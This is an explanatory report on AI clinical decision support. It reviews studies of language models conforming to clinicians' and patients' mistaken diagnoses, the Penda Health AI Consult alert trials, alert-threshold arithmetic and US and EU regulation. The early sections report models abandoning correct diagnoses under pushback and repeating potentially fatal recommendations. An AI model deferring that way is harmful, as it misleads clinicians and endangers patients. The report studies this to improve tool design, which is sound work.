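A doctor who types a suspected diagnosis into a model can change its answer, even if the model has been instructed to work independently. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each configuration analyzed every case 20 times without a clinician's input, 20 times with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a misleading list that left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps that could delay diagnosis or harm the patient.

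Expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Llama 3.3 70B lost 17.2 and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. These losses may understate the danger when a doctor is sure of a wrong diagnosis, because the misleading input only omitted the right diagnosis and didn't argue for a wrong one.

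GPT-4o also copied from answers that real doctors had written in an earlier trial. Of the 92 sets of answers, Lopez and colleagues set aside 25 that lacked both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. With the other 67, GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor in 8.3% of runs before seeing the doctor's answers and in 79.4% afterwards.

The models also repeated dangerous recommendations. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. A doctor who asked only once would face a lower risk, because GPT-4o repeated only 30% of these steps in more than half of its runs.

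In another test, the model chose a final diagnosis and a simulated clinician then disagreed. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, standard | 94% | 75% | 1.3 |
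| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% | About 4 |

The ratio is calculated from the other two columns and works like the likelihood ratio of a finding. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, one of them is right, and the model gives in after reading the doctor's argument. The ratio is the factor by which the model's giving in should raise the odds that the doctor is right. GPT-4o gave in almost every time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right.

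Agreement from GPT-5 with reasoning was more informative, but its refusals weren't. It rejected about 73% of the correct arguments and 94% of the wrong ones, so a refusal should lower the odds that the doctor is right only slightly, to about 0.8 times what they were. A doctor who had found the weak pulse might well fail to get it to agree.

Giving reasons had opposite effects on different models. A wrong argument with reasons moved GPT-5, run without reasoning, away from the right diagnosis 46% of the time, compared with 17% for a bare assertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved away from it 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment, but their experiment can't confirm this. heise online's *Medical False Statements* describes another study in which models accepted false medical statements more often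 when the text said an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them.

Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input for GPT-5 (without reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Misleading input then no longer reduced how often the models listed the right diagnosis, and the models kept the benefit of expert input. A doctor who has mistaken a look-alike for a textbook case probably feels confident and wouldn't think to add such a statement, but software could add it every time.

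### Patients who have already diagnosed themselves

Patients can influence a model in the same way. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned 1,273 MedQA questions into conversations in which GPT-4o mini played the patient. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and emphasized whatever seemed to support it, without leaving out the contrary facts. After three rounds, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

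| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, patient with a mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing when the patient had a mistaken belief. All six models tested are old by now, and the two strongest lost the least accuracy.

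Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. This is much weaker evidence of conformity than the drop in accuracy. With three wrong options, a third of errors would match by chance, and the researchers had picked the most plausible wrong option as the belief.

Instructing the models to watch for bias or to separate facts from opinions helped only slightly and inconsistently. Giving the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, for the final diagnosis raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 39 points for most models. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to separating conversation from diagnosis. But o1-mini is built for reasoning, so the improvement might instead come from using a stronger model. Giving the conversation to a fresh copy of the original model would distinguish the two explanations.

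Many real patients wouldn't hold to their beliefs as firmly as the simulated patients did, but real people bring other difficulties. The University of Oxford reports a study in which members of the public made no better medical decisions with language models than with their usual methods, partly because they often didn't know what information the model needed.

### Keeping the two opinions separate

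A second opinion is most useful when it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor and a model are each wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and that their errors are independent. The model will be right in 16 of the 20 cases the doctor gets wrong, so its disagreement could alert the doctor to those mistakes. If the model is given the doctor's answer first and copies it half the time, it will correctly disagree in only 8 of the 20 cases and appear to confirm many of the other 12 mistakes.

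Lopez and colleagues reused doctors' answers from a trial that tested whether the physician or the model should give an opinion first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, in which 70 American physicians worked through up to six vignettes with a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, physicians saw the model's analysis before answering. In the other, they answered first, gave the model their responses along with the vignette, and could then revise their answers.

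| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Physicians' answers before using the model | 75% | Not reported separately |

The two orders didn't differ significantly in overall score, and years of experience made no significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The 75% baseline comes from the physician-first group's own initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

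Neither order kept both opinions separate. The physician-first group committed to an answer, but the model then read it. According to *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of the trial, Everett and colleagues had told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. Its list nevertheless included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled physician-first cases, compared with one of 29 model-first cases, where it hadn't seen the physician's answers. This copying may be one reason having physicians answer first didn't give better results.

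Software could prevent the copying by sending the model only the patient's findings and hiding its answer until the doctor has written one. Lopez and colleagues recommend only the first step, getting the model's list before entering any human reasoning. A trial of both steps together would need a third group, in which the doctor and the model each gave an answer before receiving the other's.

The extra time would probably be modest. Physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six participants who hadn't followed the procedure raised the difference to 92 seconds. Over a shift of 20 patients, that would add about 19 to 31 minutes. That much time matters in a busy emergency department, but the delay might be acceptable for the few patients whose treatment would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong.

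Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, and nine described using AI to check an assessment they had already made. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three of the 17 admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. A trainee who includes the suspected diagnosis in the question also risks having the AI repeat it, which can look like confirmation.

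Having a doctor and a model answer separately prevents copying, but it doesn't make their errors independent. If both learned the textbook picture of a heart attack, both may mistake the same aortic dissection for one.

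## When to alert the clinician and what the alert should say

Even a good detector of look-alike cases will interrupt doctors mostly with false alarms. Suppose, with invented rates, that 20 of 1,000 patients have a look-alike presentation, and that a detector flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. It catches 16 and misses 4. It also flags 98 of the other 980, so doctors receive 114 alerts, of which 16 (14%) are correct.

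A flagged patient's chance of being a look-alike case rises from 2% to 14%, and an unflagged patient's falls below 0.5%. But a doctor who sees six false alerts for every correct one may stop reading them.

The ratio gets much worse when the disease is rarer. A detector with the same error rates, run on all 630,275 visits in the Swedish study, would catch about 78 of the 98 cases of acute aortic syndrome and raise about 63,000 false alerts, or about 800 for each correct alert. At a minute per alert, doctors would spend more than 1,000 hours reviewing them. Such a detector is only practical if it runs on a narrower group, such as patients with chest pain who are about to receive a clot-dissolving drug.

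### Setting the threshold

An alert is worth raising if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of acting on it. If the doctor always follows the alert and the next test is always right, the rule is roughly:

alert if odds of the overlooked disease > (cost of an unnecessary test + clinician's time) ÷ harm of a miss

In the earlier odds example, the threshold for a CT scan was 1 to 50. If the doctor's time adds a fifth to the cost of the scan, the threshold rises only slightly, to about 1 to 42.

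Delay may matter more, because most patients with a weak pulse in that example were having a heart attack, and waiting for a scan would leave their heart muscle without blood for longer. If the delay made an unnecessary scan five times as harmful, the threshold would be 1 to 10, the same as the odds given a weak pulse, and interrupting the doctor would be no better or worse than not interrupting.

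A detector usually gives a score, and its designers choose the minimum score that triggers an alert. This table adds two invented settings to the original one, again for 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are look-alike cases.

| Setting | Look-alike cases caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Extra false alerts per extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 | 29 | 29% | 2 |
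| Middle | 16 | 98 | 14% | 17 |
| Loose | 19 | 294 | 6% | 65 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alert, the middle setting is best. Switching to the loose setting catches three more cases but adds 65 false alerts for each of them, even though its overall average is only about 15 per case caught. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the loose setting would be worth using.

This assumes that doctors respond to every alert, and they don't. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are sensible, because the alert is wrong or the doctor already knows about the problem. But doctors who see too many unhelpful alerts can start dismissing useful ones too, which is called alert fatigue. A more sensitive detector can therefore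 help fewer patients. If doctors acted on 70% of alerts at the middle setting and 30% at the loose one, the middle setting would help 11 look-alike patients and the loose one only 6.

### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

The most detailed evidence on alerts from a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes during the visit.

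In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark.
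- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda set the thresholds by giving the model written definitions and examples of each color, and it had to adjust them repeatedly. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have required a drastic change in how the clinics worked. Acknowledging a red alert in early versions also triggered a new check, which could produce a series of pop-ups. Without the green checkmark, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

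Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In a suspected heart attack, an alert would similarly come too late if it appeared after the doctor had given the clot-dissolving drug.

From January to April 2025, Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Based on the paper's figure of one error avoided per 18 visits, the diagnostic error rate was about 35% without the tool and 29% with it.

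Some of that improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the raters saw only the record and the tool prompts clinicians to document more. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether the diagnosis was an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### What the colors predicted

Korom and colleagues compared the last color shown in each category with the physicians' ratings. For clinicians who didn't have the tool, the researchers used the color the tool would have shown.

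| Final color | Error in diagnosis | Error in choice of tests | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 29.4% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 32.5% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 30.7% | 33.6% |

The colors sorted visits by their risk of diagnostic and treatment errors. But physicians found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits that ended in green, so a green result shouldn't reassure anyone much. The colors didn't predict errors in the choice of tests at all. That is a concern for look-alike cases, where the most useful alert points to a test that nobody has ordered.

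### How clinicians' responses changed

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. In the first month, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the alerts. The reduction in diagnostic errors that month was 6% and could have been due to chance.

Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians. Managers and respected colleagues discussed real cases with them, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Because Penda changed several things at about the same time, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from coaching.

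Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to keep the alert from appearing. Even 35% is a lot of interruptions, about three times the rate in the 114-alert example.

The left-in-red rate is a risky target because some alerts are wrong. By the end of the study, a tenth of clinicians with the tool had a rate of zero. They may have been fixing every real problem or deferring to the model too readily.

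### The later randomized trial

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned escalations to emergency care, and missed diagnoses.

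Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

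Reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. Those records had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians may already have learned from the alerts.

Six Kenyan family physicians formed a panel that reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Question | Result |
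|---|---|
| Was the model's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly 918, neutral 40, somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate 42 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The advice was usually good, but clinicians' responses to it were usually unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts completely, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part. Counting only outright overrides would miss these responses. With a suspected dissection, partly following the advice could mean ordering the scan but giving the clot-dissolving drug before the result arrives.

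This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why clinicians rarely followed its advice in full. Still, an alert can matter a great deal to an individual patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who credits AI Consult with catching a child's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She said the child would otherwise have gone home.

Neither study reports results for look-alike cases. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment, so the trial can't show how doctors would respond to an alert about a dissection.

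### Does telling doctors to think again help?

An alert works only if the doctor then reconsiders the diagnosis. Researchers have tested several ways to prompt this without a computer, with mixed results.

The most encouraging experiment used cases much like the ones at issue here. In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010), 36 residents evaluated some cases and then quickly diagnosed others, a few of which had similar findings but a different diagnosis. The second-year residents did worse on these. Accuracy improved when residents went back over the same cases in a structured way, weighing the findings for and against each diagnosis. The experiment had no group that took a second look without this structure, so the second look itself may explain some of the improvement.

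Other attempts have failed. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) state their result in their title, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested SLOW, a short mental checklist designed to make doctors pause and question their first diagnosis, and found that it did not significantly reduce errors.

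These results fit the view that many errors come from gaps in knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know that a dissection can cause ST changes could reconsider the case at length and still diagnose a heart attack. A general instruction to reconsider gives that doctor no new information. An alert that names the disease and the finding might help more, although none of these experiments tested an alert.

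### Two alerts for the same patient

Take a patient with chest pain, ST changes, raised troponin and a weak pulse in the left arm. The doctor has diagnosed a heart attack and is about to order tenecteplase. A vague alert might read:

> Diagnostic uncertainty. AI confidence in this diagnosis is low. Please review before proceeding.

A specific one might read:

> Aortic dissection is possible. The left arm pulse is weak, which is unusual in a heart attack. ST changes and raised troponin can occur in both. Right arm blood pressure is not recorded. Measure it now, and consider CT of the aorta before giving tenecteplase.

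A vague alert leaves the doctor to work out what is wrong, and the most natural response is to reread the ECG and troponin, which seem to confirm a heart attack. If the alert is triggered by low model confidence, it might also never appear, since confidence is often high on look-alike cases.

The specific alert names the finding that doesn't fit, the disease it suggests and the test that would confirm or rule out that disease. It also addresses the ST changes and troponin, because those results are the doctor's best reason for dismissing the alert. The missing blood pressure is worth requesting because it takes a minute to measure and can show whether the weak pulse is real. It shouldn't replace the scan, because many patients with a dissection have normal blood pressure in both arms.

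A specific alert can also do more damage when it is wrong. It could anchor the doctor on dissection and delay treatment for a real heart attack. GPT-4's wrong first diagnoses misled radiologists in much the same way in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Calling dissection "possible" may not prevent this. An alert could also give a probability, but only if someone has checked that the system's probabilities are accurate for patients like this one.

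AI Consult's alerts specify a reason and an action, but no group of clinicians received vague alerts for comparison. The choice to make alerts specific therefore rests on inference, as do most of the other choices in the example.

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Graded alerts that include a reason and an action | Two studies randomized clinicians to the whole package: better-rated records, no significant change in treatment failure |
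| Automatic checks instead of a button | Penda's experience with successive versions, no randomized comparison |
| Coaching clinicians to respond | Before-and-after comparison, mixed with technical improvements |
| Pop-ups for serious problems and a bell for others | Testing with staff, no trial of one against the other |
| Alerting before the clinician commits to a plan | Testing with staff |
| Naming the mismatched finding, the rival disease and the deciding test | Inferred from studies of diagnostic reasoning |
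| Asking for a finding that nobody recorded | Inferred from incomplete records |

A clinic could fairly easily test whether to use a pop-up or a bell. It could randomly show the same moderate concern in one form or the other, then compare how often clinicians responded correctly and how their responses to later alerts changed. A pop-up seems justified for a dissection alert even without that trial, because the next treatment step could be fatal and the doctor may have only minutes to stop it.

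### What US guidance recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, explains which software the law exempts. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing. (It may use a clinician's written report of one.)
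2. It displays or analyzes medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software point out "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". It also recommends describing how developers tested the software and identifying any patient groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. The most important information should come first, with more detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

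The specific dissection alert would fit these recommendations well, since it shows what is missing and why the software raised the concern. But the guidance doesn't clearly recommend a warning about a finding that conflicts with the diagnosis. "Unexpected" in the guidance may only mean a value the software can't handle, such as an impossible blood pressure, and a weak pulse is an ordinary, valid entry.

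An emergency dissection alert probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because the user is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Without the exemption, the alert would count as a device, and other FDA rules would apply. The disclosure advice is therefore written for software that supports less urgent decisions, and it is not binding.

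Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the FDA's 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the law and held back new tools. Kenya's regulator, by contrast, decided that AI Consult fell outside its oversight, according to Agweyu and colleagues.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that AI-enabled medical devices remain in that category. Two of the Act's articles are most directly relevant to alerts.

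*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires the instructions for use to state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If a developer's tests show that accuracy drops on look-alike cases, the instructions would presumably have to include this. But a doctor treating a patient with chest pain is unlikely to have read them recently.

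The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. A developer could help meet this duty by alerting the clinician each time a patient's findings conflict with the system's diagnosis, but the article doesn't require such alerts, and the developer could choose other measures.

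These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* includes medical devices among these products. Systems already on the market by that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The law also lets the Commission limit duties that overlap with equally protective rules in other laws. Taylor Wessing notes a separate proposal to make medical device law the main framework for these products, so the requirements may change again.

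*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Training alone didn't reliably protect the physicians in Pakistan from a model's errors. A hospital that wants doctors to question a diagnosis probably has to give them the conflicting finding and enough time to check it, as well as a warning about their own bias.
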